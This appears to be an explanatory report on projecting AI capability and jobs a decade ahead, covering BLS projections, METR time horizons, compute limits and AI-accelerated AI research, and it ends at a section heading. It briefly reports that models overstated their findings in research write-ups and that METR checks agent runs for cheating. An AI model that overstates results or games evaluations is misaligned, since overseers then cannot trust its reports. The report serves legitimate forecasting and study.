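# Projecting AI capability and employment 7 to 15 years ahead: what direction can and cannot tell

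## What does it mean to call a ten-year projection directional?

A directional projection is a claim about which way things will change, or in what order, but not by how much. For example, "The United States will have fewer data entry clerks in 2035 than in 2025" is directional. "It will have 26 percent fewer" also specifies the size of the decline, so it can be wrong in many more ways. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and work often make only directional projections when they look a decade ahead, because AI systems change from month to month, employers reorganize over years, and nobody can predict with much accuracy how the two will combine.

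The advice to read for direction also comes from people who publish exact numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a statistical agency of the US Department of Labor, publishes the main official outlook for American jobs. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) gives growth from 2025 to 2035 to a tenth of a percent, but in the same release the bureau suggests that readers look at "the direction and relative size of projected changes" instead of the precise values. The reason for this advice is that a direction is often safer than a number, though some directions are as uncertain as any number. The useful question is when one can know the direction of a change without knowing its size.

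### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

"Forecast", "projection" and "scenario" have different technical meanings, though people use them as synonyms in everyday speech. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A projection is what follows from a set of assumptions. A scenario is one possible path, which need not be the most likely.

In its handbook of methods, the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls its ten-year figures "a projection and not a forecast". The bureau says forecasters try to predict actual outcomes in the near term, so their users care about the values themselves, while a projection gives a plausible picture of long-run trends. The bureau assumes no major new war, natural disaster or pandemic, no change in existing laws, an economy at about full employment in the final year, and technology advancing at roughly its past pace. According to the technical note to the bureau's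 *Employment Projections*, the figures describe "what would be expected to happen under these specific assumptions".

The assumptions about full employment and the pace of technology matter most when the subject is AI. BLS assumes full employment, so it projects the labor force first and derives the number of jobs from it. If AI made every industry more productive by the same proportion, output in the bureau's framework would rise and employment would not change. The projected growth in total jobs is therefore not evidence that AI will not reduce employment, because the projection assumes full employment from the start. The bureau also warns that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its projection methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results".

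Climate scientists draw the same distinctions a little differently. In the IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, part of an assessment by the United Nations' climate panel, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". The panel's newer definitions, reproduced in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms*, distinguish predictions from projections by their starting point. A climate prediction starts from the present state of the climate and estimates its actual course, while a climate projection simulates the response to an assumed path of emissions. Similarly, a jobs forecast for next year would start from this year's vacancies, interest rates and layoffs, while a projection for 2035 starts from an assumed population and pace of technical change.

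In practice, the terms overlap. BLS describes its figures as a "potential scenario" in the technical note and as "likely outcomes" in the handbook, and under the climate panel's older rule, anything labeled likely is close to being a forecast. The most useful way to distinguish a forecast from a projection is by how one treats a miss. A forecast that misses was wrong, but when a projection misses, one has to ask whether its assumptions held, because the reasoning may have been sound and the premises false. That is a legitimate defense of a projection, though it is little help to someone who relied on the projection to choose a training course.

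### Points, ranges and probabilities

A forecaster can express a belief about the future as a single value (a point estimate), a range that probably contains the answer, or the probability of a defined event. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) includes all three. It reports a survey of economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave all-things-considered forecasts and forecasts under stated conditions, including a "rapid" scenario in which AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

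The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study for general readers, reports the economists' forecasts of the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. The rate was 62.6 percent in 2025. The economists' point estimate for 2050 under the rapid scenario is 55 percent, with an 80 percent credible interval (the range they think has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value) of 45.5 to 61 percent. They give the rapid scenario itself a 14 percent probability.

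The direction of a projected change can be clearer than its size. Participation falls by 1.6 percentage points at the top of that range and by 17.1 at the bottom, a more than tenfold difference, but the whole range lies below the starting value. Given the scenario, these economists are fairly confident that participation will fall but have little idea by how much.

For economic growth, by contrast, their interval for 2050 under the rapid scenario runs from 1 to 7 percent a year. Without assuming any scenario, they expect 2.5 percent. Much of the interval lies above that figure, but some lies below, so it does not settle even whether rapid AI progress goes with faster growth. A range shows direction only if all of it lies on one side of the value it is compared with, so even a narrow range from minus 1 to plus 1 percent leaves the direction open when compared with zero.

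These intervals record experts' beliefs, which may be mistaken, and by construction they leave a one-in-five chance that the outcome falls outside them. The economists attributed only about half of the fall in participation to AI, so the direction of participation does not by itself show the direction of AI's effect on it.

### Sign, ranking and conditional claims

People who call a projection directional may have any of three commitments in mind. This division is a working convention for this report, not a standard taxonomy.

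A **sign claim** holds that a quantity will be higher, or lower, at a stated date than at a stated starting date. For example, TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects a 26 percent decline in the number of data entry clerks by 2035. The same projection without the percentage would be a sign claim. A sign claim does not describe the years between its two dates, and BLS does not project employment for those years either. If an occupation grew until 2031 and then shrank below its 2025 level by 2035, a claim of decline would be correct, but a student who entered the occupation in 2027 would have seen four years of growth first.

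A projection's sign also depends on what it counts. In the 2026 projections, office and administrative support jobs decline while total employment grows, so "AI will reduce jobs" has no definite sign until someone says which jobs. Lee (2026), in *Position*, argues that a prediction about AI and labor has to specify its outcome, its level of aggregation (task, firm, occupation, whole economy) and its time span. Lee also insists that capability does not imply adoption. "AI will be able to do more of a bookkeeper's tasks in 2035" gives a direction for AI capability, but it does not by itself imply anything about the number of bookkeepers.

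The sign of an effect is also more certain for some outcomes than for others. Karger and colleagues find near-universal agreement in the research literature that more capable AI tends to raise productivity. But in the studies they review, estimates of how much it adds to annual growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain) range from about 0.07 to 1.3 percentage points. For employment, even the sign is uncertain. In standard economic models, rapid technical change could raise or lower employment in the short run, partly because automating some tasks makes other human tasks more valuable.

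A **ranking claim** is a claim that one thing will grow more than another, for example that healthcare support jobs will grow more than office support jobs through 2035. This could be true even if both groups shrank, as long as healthcare support shrank less. Rankings are useful because some errors cancel. If a long recession cut employment everywhere by similar proportions, every projected number would be too high, but the order could still be right. Errors don't cancel when an unexpected change affects only one group, as it would if cheap, capable care robots arrived while office software stalled.

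A **conditional claim** is about what follows if something else happens, such as "if AI advances faster, fewer adults will be in the labor force." This form suits people who have views about economics but none about the pace of AI research. However, the economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance, and if it doesn't occur, nobody will be able to check what they said about it. Assuming a given pace of AI progress also leaves much of the disagreement in place. When Karger and colleagues broke down their experts' disagreement about the long-run economy, most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon such AI would arrive.

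People also call a trend in opinion directional, but it is different from all of these claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, describes how estimates of when human-level AI will arrive have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. The report calls the directional signal robust and the dates highly sensitive to definitions. But that signal is a change in forecasts, and forecasters who read the same news can all revise in the same direction and still be wrong.

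### Why 7 to 15 years

Lead time is the number of years between when a projection is made and the date it is about. The BLS published its projection for 2035 in August 2026, so its lead time is nine years, although it measures change over the ten years from 2025. For projections made in late 2026, lead times of 7 to 15 years cover 2033 to 2041.

Projections for nearer dates can draw on orders and construction. According to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*, Amazon's cloud business had already sold most of its 2027 capacity and a good part of its 2028 capacity, excluding its EC2 server-rental service. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the US pipeline will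 complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later, though the money for these projects has not necessarily been raised. A building completed in 2031 may well be in use in 2040, so contracts and construction still provide some evidence about AI in 2035, but much less than they do about AI in 2028.

The span extends to 15 years because people's schooling, careers and retirements unfold over periods that long. A worker who is 25 in 2026 will be 40 in 2041, with more than half of a career left. A child who starts school at six in 2026 will be 21. Today's 52-year-old will be 67, so a pension plan has to assume something about work in those years, whether or not anyone can make a good assumption. Schools and governments already use projections to plan. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that state workforce agencies build their own projections on the national ones, and that policymakers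 use both when they decide on training programs and funding.

The limits of 7 and 15 years are a planning convention and don't mark any change in AI or the labor market in 2033 or 2041. Others use different periods. BLS works with ten-year periods, and Karger and colleagues asked about 2030 and 2050, which fall on either side of the span. The span could also start too late to include the most important change, since some of the forecasters whom Sarma and colleagues consider credible expect human-level AI within one to four years.

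### False precision, and never being wrong

The economist Charles Manski has for years criticized exact ten-year projections as "incredible certitude". In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) discusses a 2017 estimate by the Congressional Budget Office and a congressional tax committee that a health care bill would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The office acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no measure of the uncertainty. Manski objects that people who take such a figure as accurate see no reason to diversify, or to pay for research that would improve it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that the exact impact of new technologies ten years out is "impossible to predict with precision".

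In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that no observer can gather all the facts that determine an outcome in a system as complex as a market. Economists can therefore make only what he called pattern predictions, which describe the general features of a result but not its details. In his example of a ball game, someone who knows the rules can say what kinds of play to expect, but to predict the score they would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment. Hayek preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to exact claims that are probably false.

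The opposite worry is that a forecaster who gives only a direction can never be proved wrong. In his talk *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Tetlock (2015), who ran large forecasting tournaments, described pundits who have learned to sound daring without risking anything. They make vivid claims but omit the conditions, time frame and likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. "AI will transform work over the coming decade" is a claim of this kind.

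Even a directional claim that can fail may be too easy to get right. Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, pointed out that two groups are never exactly alike, so enough data will show a difference in one direction or the other. A false theory that predicts only a direction therefore has about an even chance of success. Meehl, in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, contrasted this with physics, where theories predict numerical values and better instruments make the test harder to pass. In psychology, better studies raise even a worthless theory's chance of success toward one half. Similarly, employment in an occupation will almost never be identical in 2025 and 2035, so a coin toss would predict the direction of change correctly about half the time.

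The two worries can be reconciled because they concern different parts of a claim. Manski objects to digits that nobody can support and recommends giving a low and a high figure instead. Tetlock objects to missing dates and conditions. Hayek insisted that pattern predictions must be open to refutation. "BLS will count fewer office support jobs in 2035 than in 2025" contains no false precision, and the bureau's own statistics can refute it. Lykken's point still applies, so getting a single direction right deserves little credit, and such claims need careful wording and scoring. A correct ranking can deserve more credit. Five occupational groups can finish in 120 orders, so a blind guess at the full order would rarely succeed, although someone who copied the previous decade's order might do quite well.

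## How is a trend in AI capability carried forward to 2035, and what could bend it?

To project AI capability to 2035, forecasters usually pick a measure of capability, fit a curve to its past values and extend the curve. Some also model what drives the trend, mainly computing power and research effort, and ask how those drivers will change. Either way, they need a measure that will still work after nine more years of progress. Most AI benchmarks won't, because models soon answer almost every question correctly, which leaves scores little room to rise.

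METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure for projecting AI capability, the time horizon, in March 2025. It measures an AI system's capability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the system can do, so it has no built-in maximum.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure in detail. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to do tasks from those fields as quickly as they can. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finished in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, the square root of one times four. Where METR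 lacks reliable human times, it relies mainly on experts' estimates.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools, for example to run the code it writes. METR runs each agent six times on each task, and reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated.

Agents tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

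p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the agent's probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls off with length. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80 percent, which happens when (t / h)^k equals one quarter. If k is 1, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours has an 80 percent horizon of only one hour. Any statement about a time horizon therefore needs its success rate.

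The result measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also notes that its human testers are new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be, so an employee who knew the project would probably need less time.

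Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. If horizons double at regular intervals, the points lie along a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + (release date) / D

Here a is a constant and D is the doubling time. METR also tried fitting linear and hyperbolic curves to models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and found that the exponential fitted much better.

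### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's original data gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models. The revision made the recent trend steeper. It reduced the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

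The projection for 2035 depends heavily on which of these periods one extends. The long record includes more of the ups and downs of AI development, but it gives too slow a rate if progress has permanently sped up. A fit to the years since 2024 follows the recent pace more closely, but it uses two years of data to project nine years ahead.

Some of the steepening came from the choice of tasks. When METR retested the same models on the new set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones makes the trend line steeper.

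METR also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the other 26. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would also double, which would raise the trend line without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in the human times in the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical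 expert, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

Another assumption is that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range after GPT-4, whose horizon was about three and a half minutes, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may have required less real improvement than the plot suggests. That would be a reason to adjust the recent rate before extending it.

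The essay *How to game the METR plot* objects that people draw large conclusions from as few as 14 tasks. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. The model succeeded on roughly 60 percent of tasks between one and two hours long, yet its estimated 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long and those failures pulled the fitted curve down. This is a strong objection to comparing two models released a few months apart, but a weaker one to the long trend, since horizons have grown from minutes to hours and a distortion of this size would not hide that growth.

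The good fit of the exponential is also weak evidence about the future, because growth toward a ceiling follows an S-shaped curve whose early part looks almost exactly exponential. Suppose horizons could never exceed 2,000 hours, about one year of full-time work. Under the standard formula for such growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so at a horizon of 16 hours it would have fallen by 0.8 percent, too little to detect in METR's data. METR says it did not fit an S-curve for a related reason, which is that with no visible slowdown, tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The lack of a bend so far therefore doesn't rule out AI reaching a ceiling well before 2035.

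### From 16 hours in 2026 to 2035

A worked example of these growth rates starts with a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, a round figure rather than a measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models could not do.

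If the horizon doubles every D months, it would be 16 × 2^(108/D) hours in March 2035, which is 108 months after the starting date. A work-year, defined here as 2,000 hours, is about seven doublings from 16 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings by March 2035 | Time horizon in March 2035 | Horizon reaches one work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 | about 4 work-years | March 2033 |
| 7 months | 15.4 | about 350 work-years | April 2030 |
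| 4.3 months | 25.1 | about 290,000 work-years | September 2028 |

The seven-month row follows the long-run trend and the 4.3-month row follows the trend since 2023. The 12-month row illustrates a marked slowdown.

The growth rate affects the projection far more than the starting level does. Replacing 16 hours with either end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 changes every horizon in the table by a factor of about three or four. At a doubling time of seven months, the 2035 figure would then range from roughly 120 to 1,450 work-years. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 4.3 multiplies the 2035 figure by more than 800, because the difference in growth rate compounds over the whole period.

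The assumed doubling time affects the date AI reaches a given level far less than it affects the level in 2035. The 2035 horizons in the table differ by a factor of about 70,000, but the dates when the horizon reaches one work-year all fall within four and a half years. The time needed to reach a fixed level is the number of doublings times the doubling time, so halving the doubling time halves the wait. News coverage in November 2026 reported a faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, which would raise the 2035 figure to about 8.6 million work-years but bring the one-year date forward by only five months, to April 2028. A forecaster who has to make a prediction will usually do better to give a range of dates for reaching a level than to give a level for 2035.

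Some claims about 2035 hold true across a wide range of growth rates. The horizon will reach one work-year by March 2035 if the doubling time averages about 15 months or less. That is roughly twice the long-run figure, so the claim would still be true if progress slowed by half. It is even safer to claim that the best AI of 2035 will have a longer horizon than the best AI of 2026, because developers can keep running the models they already have and any improvement makes the claim true. But a claim that holds under almost any assumption does little to help someone choose a career.

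The largest numbers in the table also fit poorly with the definition of the measure, because no single expert could complete a task of 350 work-years in a 40-year career. Splitting the work among many people does not help, since METR counts only tasks that can't be trivially divided into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon passes 40 work-years in 2033 on the seven-month line and in 2030 on the 4.3-month line. The lines can be extended past those dates, but nobody could time one person doing tasks that long.

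The table is also based on a constant doubling time, and small, steady changes in that time have large effects. If the next doubling took 4.3 months and each one after it took 10 percent longer than the last, the horizon in March 2035 would be about 74 work-years instead of 290,000. If each doubling instead took 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 43 months, in October 2029. An infinite horizon could mean that AI can do tasks of any length that people can do. Changes like these are a large part of why the error of a long extrapolation grows with its lead time.

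### Tasks that a program cannot check

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had added tasks that it thinks would take people far longer than its earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. A horizon of 40 hours by the fall of 2026 would lie between the seven-month and 4.3-month lines of the worked example. This is only a rough check, because the new tasks differ from the old ones and most of their human times are estimates.

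METR also added work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

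One reason to expect this gap is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This has worked very well in coding and mathematics, where a program can score millions of attempts. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Extending the trend in checkable tasks to all work means assuming that the skills carry over, or that developers will find another way to train the skills that don't.

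Data from inside AI companies suggest the gap is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the company figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

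If AI's time horizons on real work were shorter than on METR's tasks but grew at the same rate, the gap would matter less for 2035 than it seems. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of three years at a seven-month doubling time and less than two years at 4.3 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap widened from June to October 2026, when OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success rose much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continued, the METR trend would be the wrong line to extend for ordinary work. But four months is a very short period for estimating a growth rate. Naam also responds to the objections that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be further ahead.

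METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though at different absolute levels, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. That favors ranking kinds of tasks over forecasting a single horizon for all of them. AI will handle long tasks with checkable results earlier than equally long tasks that depend on judgment. How these differences affect employment is a separate question, because AI can succeed at a task without anyone losing a job.

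### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

An alternative to the time horizon is to combine many existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score on a common scale. The model's expected result then depends on the difference between the two:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − B)))

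where C is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and s describes how sharply results on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The statistical fit finds the values of C, B and s that best reproduce all the known results together.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 90 percent on an easy benchmark and 10 percent on a hard one, while model Y took only the hard one and scored 50 percent. If s is 1 for both benchmarks, model X's scores place them 4.4 units apart in difficulty, and model Y is 2.2 units more capable than model X. Model Y should therefore score about 99 percent on the easy benchmark. Chains of such comparisons can link models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks are too easy to separate the newest models.

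This approach doesn't require timing people on very long tasks. It also assumes nothing about how capability changes over time or with computing power, so a bend in the trend can show up in the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The disadvantage for a projection to 2035 is that the index's units have no everyday meaning. If a line through past scores reaches 300 in 2035, we can say how many units AI will have gained since 2026, but not what it will be able to do. Analysts can convert the index into time horizons, as Naam did to compare METR's chart with company data, but the conversion brings back the uncertainty about very long tasks. A single scale also hides uneven progress. If a model improves greatly at mathematics but barely at judging arguments, its score depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index includes.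 Since benchmarks with automatic scoring are the easiest to build, a combined index can share METR's bias toward checkable work.

### If computing power grows more slowly

Extending a curve assumes that whatever produced the past growth will continue. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, has grown exponentially along with the time horizon, but spending on it cannot keep growing at that pace indefinitely. If a developer spent $1 billion on a training run in 2026 and tripled the amount every year, the run in 2035 would cost nearly $20 trillion, well over half of the annual output of the US economy. Cheaper computing would let the same money buy more calculation, but spending growth still has to slow at some point, and it is hard to predict when.

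Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how slower growth in compute could affect the trend. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, the methods that get more capability out of the same computing power, and that algorithms improve because companies spend compute on experiments. A compute slowdown would therefore slow the trend in two ways, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Since both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute.

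Under this rule, if compute grew half as fast as before, a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months. The worked example from March 2026 would then reach about 1.7 work-years in March 2035 instead of 350. Whitfill and colleagues used a projection in which OpenAI's compute grows more slowly than in the past, and found that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

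The weak point is the link between compute and algorithms. Both improved steadily over the same years, so the historical record alone cannot separate their effects, and Whitfill and colleagues add only limited experimental evidence. Their assumptions also rule out a case that other forecasters consider central, in which AI systems do the research themselves and keep improving algorithms without much more compute. Anyone who thinks this case is likely will see the seven-year delay as an estimate that holds only if growth in compute slows and AI does not take over the research.

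Construction plans give some evidence on whether the condition will hold. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 gigawatts of US data centers by 2032, an average of roughly 25 to 30 gigawatts a year, which is close to the count for 2027 alone. The two counts differ in coverage, and companies will announce more projects for the early 2030s, but the plans look more like steady additions than additions that double every year. With steady additions, the percentage growth of the total falls over time. Better chips would offset part of this by doing more calculation per watt. Power and money could also become scarce at the same time.

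Even forecasters who expect very rapid progress allow for such limits. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that they expected growth in training compute and human labor to slow, which would slow AI progress, not counting AI's own contribution to research. They work at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast AI development.

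A shortage of training data could also bend the trend, and it would do so much earlier for some kinds of work than for others. Developers can generate large numbers of coding and math problems with checkable answers. For work that requires judgment, a useful training signal may need a human expert's opinion or a result that takes months to arrive, and more computing power does not supply either.

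### If AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's main forecasting tool, includes the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. It combines training compute and algorithmic progress into "effective compute", which is the amount of computation needed to reach the same capability with a fixed set of methods. In the model, AI becomes more useful for coding and research as effective compute grows. This speeds up algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute further.

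One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To estimate when this will happen, the modelers originally chose a time horizon that such a system would need and worked out how much effective compute would produce it. That choice depends heavily on judgment. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had been impressive. He and Lifland also cut their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Together with new data, these changes moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

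Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who use this method themselves, say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon would be enough to replace human engineers, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

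They therefore added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. They prefer the uplift method. Since an uplift of 1 means no speedup, they track uplift minus 1, estimate how fast it doubles, and extend the trend to the level they expect of an Automated Coder. For example, if uplift went from 1.5 to 2 to 3, the tracked quantity would have doubled twice, from 0.5 to 1 to 2. This method measures an effect on actual work, but it is still an extrapolation and needs its own guess about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

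In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence that this feedback was already happening. METR had extensive access to the company and found that AI capabilities there, measured on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, were advancing about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

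Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than a doubling of research labor. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that growth in effective compute comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If training runs continued to grow as before, algorithmic progress would have to triple to double overall growth if algorithms had supplied half of the earlier growth, or rise 2.5-fold if they had supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2- to 3-fold to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

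Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter about equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute unchanged, doubling output then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is a tenfold increase in effective labor. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelvefold. It is encouraging that the two figures roughly agree, but Cotra's would change a great deal under a different assumption about the importance of compute.

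Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier in response to METR's estimate. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They use this term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. If they are right, the largest change in the growth rate will come before 2033, and a line fitted to data from before 2026 will be of little use for projecting 2033 to 2041.

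Epoch AI's evidence from the previous month suggests a longer wait. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results cannot show whether they would have invented it.

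These findings are compatible with METR's. An AI system that writes code, runs experiments and finds errors can make human researchers much faster while they still supply the main ideas. Replacing the researchers requires the ability that Epoch AI tested, so Epoch AI's result is stronger evidence against the 2027 forecast than against the claim that research has already accelerated. However, Epoch AI's test covered only one kind of invention, and Anthropic's staff were using internal models. A stronger test would need a method that researchers had kept out of the models' training data, which becomes harder as developers train on more recent text.

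Forecasters also disagree about whether the acceleration would feed itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), stresses METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns were visible yet. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but considers it "far from inevitable" that an intelligence explosion would follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. In Davidson's view, a doubling of progress without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but compute could still become the limit later, when AI labor is abundant and every new idea has to wait for an experiment. Some improvements may also appear only in larger training runs, in which case research could not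 get far ahead of the hardware.

The trend could therefore speed up and then slow down, which would make the growth rate of the next two years a poor guide to 2035. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours in March 2026, doubles every three months for two years while AI accelerates research, and then doubles every two years because compute is scarce. It would reach one work-year in December 2027, earlier than on any line in the table, but only about 23 work-years by March 2035, far below the 350 that the steady seven-month trend gives.

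## How fast do the errors of a long extrapolation grow?

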